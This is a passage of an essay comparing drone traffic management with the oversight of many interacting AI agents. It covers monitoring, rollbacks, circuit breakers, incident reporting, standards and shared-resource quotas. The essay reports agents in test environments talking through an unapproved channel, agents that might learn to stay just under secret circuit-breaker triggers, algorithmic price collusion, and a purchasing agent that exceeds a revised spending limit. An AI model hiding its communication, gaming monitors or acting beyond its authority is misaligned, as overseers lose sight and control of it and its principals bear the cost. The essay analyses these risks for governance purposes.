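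An accepted operational intent is also a kind of commitment. Chan and colleagues discuss equivalents for AI agents, such as escrow payments and smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement when its conditions are met. Software can enforce a payment on a fixed date, but it needs reliable data from a building to enforce a promise about the building's condition. A binding promise can also make an error worse if an agent misunderstands its user and commits the user's money to the wrong project.

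### A shared record

The most widely discussed protocol for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced. The Linux Foundation, which also governs the open-source drone index, released version 1.0 in March 2026. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that each agent publishes a card describing its identity and abilities, and that the agents then exchange messages about a task. Each agent keeps its own record of the task's state, and as in the prisoners' chess game, this works only while both records agree.

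Reid and colleagues give an example of an agent acting on out-of-date information. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

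The drone index solves a very similar problem with version numbers. If the marketplace had accepted deals only with the latest version of the buyer's authorisation, it would have rejected this one and made the agent check again. Version-control programs already use this approach and can reject a code change based on an outdated copy. But if thousands of agents were competing for the same stock, retries could slow them down, as they did the simulated drone providers.

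For records that span companies, Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign a log of its own agents' actions and that a common identity system link the logs. As with signed drone messages, a signature would show who vouched for an entry, not that the entry was true. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes registrars and discovery nodes, with draft internet standards and conformance tests. Such a directory helps agents find one another, but it doesn't show which accounts or files another company's agents are about to change. The drone index prevents collisions by providing that kind of advance information.

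### Monitoring

A monitor needs a trusted reference to check against. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) builds one from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's instructions. It leaves the user's request out of the reference and checks the request against it. This check guards against a user who asks for something outside the agent's job but, like the geofence at the Orlando light show, it doesn't guard against a mistake in the reference itself.

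*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) checks actions just before they take effect, whether the agent clicks on a screen or calls another program directly. One set of limits can therefore cover agents from different makers that use the same calendar, files or payment system. These checks are more independent than each maker monitoring its own product, but they cover only the environment where someone has installed them.

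Nobody has an equivalent view across companies. Each organisation can see its own agents but not the pattern they form with everyone else's, which Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. Drone supervisors who see only their own fleets have the same problem. Combining data from several organisations would help, but rivals may be reluctant to share it.

Supervisors also have limited attention. Chan and colleagues say that people may ignore frequent or complicated warnings, and that automated monitors cost money to run. As with drones, the average number of warnings would be a poor guide to staffing, because one outage or faulty update could stop many agents at once.

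### Fallbacks and incident reports

Software agents have an advantage here. A drone that stops in the air keeps using its battery, whereas an operator can often pause an agent and resume it later. Some systems can also restore an earlier saved state, and banks can reverse fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues call these tools rollbacks.

Rollbacks work least well when an action involves several organisations. Once a seller has shipped goods or another company has received confidential data, the company that ordered the goods or sent the data cannot undo the action on its own. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend clearance periods before large transactions become final. Chan and colleagues add that easy reversal may weaken the incentive to supervise agents properly, because somebody else would bear the consequences of mistakes.

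Circuit breakers could slow or pause a group of agents when its combined activity passes a limit. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. But drone rules usually have to be public, since operators need them to plan flights. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agent traffic, which a service could close during an incident while people keep using the service normally. This works only if most agents use the channel, and a sudden closure could leave many transactions half finished.

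Learning from failures is even less developed. Investigators could establish when the crane at Tolleson went up and when each drone took off because an independent agency was responsible for finding out. Reid and colleagues point out that AI incident databases mostly record harm that is already public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

*Beyond Training* (2026) considers aviation the most informative field on incident reporting. It cites a proposal to improve reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. Chan and colleagues also mention aviation's confidential reporting systems, because a company that fears bad publicity is less likely to report. AI has accident databases and company bug reports, but no comparable system covers near misses between different companies' agents.

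### Who sets the rules

In the United States, the FAA decides who may take part in drone traffic and can stop flights. The closest U.S. equivalent for AI agents is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards but does not license agents.

In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026) and published a draft paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which was open for comment until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November about the next steps. That suggests demand for a standard, but somebody would still need to enforce it once it was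 finished.

Private certification is a possible substitute, but it has a discouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a badge. The FAA avoids some of this danger by assessing traffic management services itself before operators can rely on them.

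Rules for single agents will not fill the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise at the level of the whole system.

### Harm without a distance

Distance gives drone traffic a physical measure of danger. Two drones 30 metres apart have broken a 50-metre minimum, regardless of who owns them or what they are carrying. AI agents that share a file or a budget can have similarly clear limits, but many harmful interactions between agents have no such limit.

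Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. By this definition, the surveyor who books early and blocks an urgent delivery is in conflict with the delivery company, because moving the survey would help the company without hurting the surveyor. The drones never come near each other, so to detect the conflict a monitor would have to know that the surveyor did not mind when the flight took place.

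Collusion is harder still, because every visible action can be legitimate. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms, which were not language models, had no explicit way to communicate. Higher costs could also raise prices, so an investigator would need more evidence than the prices and message logs. In drone traffic, the regulator normally wants rivals to cooperate, so UTM offers no model for detecting harmful cooperation.

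Two agents may interpret shared data differently. Metres and seconds have fixed definitions, but one company may use "deadline" to mean when goods must be sent and another to mean when they must arrive. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions in advance. This works for ordinary transactions, but companies cannot list every term in an open-ended negotiation.

Without a definition of a harmful event, a regulator cannot set a target level of safety for agents or calculate how many hours without such an event would confirm it. A company that counted only failed payments and leaked files could truthfully report no incidents even if its agents had caused other kinds of harm.

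### Copies and unofficial channels

Every extra drone costs money, needs charging and takes up space in the sky, but an AI agent's owner can copy it almost instantly. If 100 agents each start nine copies, the population grows to 1,000 and the number of possible pairs rises about a hundredfold. Some pairs may never interact, but a supervisor cannot plan for a stable population.

Copies also share flaws, which makes common-cause failure more likely. Drones from different companies often use different software, while agents from different companies may run on the same language model. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent is therefore a weaker check on the first than it appears, even if another company built it.

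Licensing works on drone operators because the FAA can withdraw a company's permission to fly, and the company cannot easily return under another name. An AI agent's identity can vanish when it finishes a task, and its owner may start another agent with no history. Penalties would have to fall on the person or company behind the agent, which again requires a way to identify them.

A drone can also affect its neighbours without sending a message, but only from nearby, where radar or a camera may detect it. AI agents have more ways to interact unseen. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had communicated through an unapproved channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

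Monitoring the official channels is therefore not enough. It makes more sense to put the strongest controls on the things agents can change, such as bank accounts, code and databases, because agents need access to them to have an effect, however they communicate. A payment limit applies even if the monitor missed the conversation that led to the payment. These controls offer less protection when the information agents exchange is itself harmful or secret.

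### Where the comparison is useful

In *The Control Tower Fallacy*, a paper from the software vendor Workato, Cox (2026) objects to the image of a control tower for AI because companies may buy displays of what their agents are doing and mistake them for control over access, data and accountability. The objection is a good one against dashboards but weaker against UTM, where a provider can refuse a flight plan before take-off.

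*Beyond Training* objects more broadly that the governance of aviation, finance and medicines offers partial lessons for AI but no complete template. It cites an earlier finding that the same is true of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

Drone traffic is most useful as a model where agents compete for a limited resource that software can count. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, so the allowance runs out early and all the tasks stall. A system can prevent this by reserving part of the allowance for each agent, comparing use with the reservation and refusing requests that exceed it, much as providers do with airspace. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough. In simulated fisheries and pastures, groups of language models with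 neutral instructions usually exhausted the shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

Managing AI agents this way would bring the same allocation problem. If agents could reserve the allowance in advance for free, their owners would have the same reason as drone operators to reserve early and ask for too much. The company running the service would need quotas or prices. Any quota would have to apply to the owner, because an owner could get around equal shares per agent by running more copies.

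Comparing AI agents to drones is misleading for price-fixing, deception and harmful information, because reservations can't prevent them. Even for shared allowances, drone traffic provides a design but doesn't show that it works under heavy load. The Dallas companies had about one drone in the air over each zone at a time, while a single company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon.
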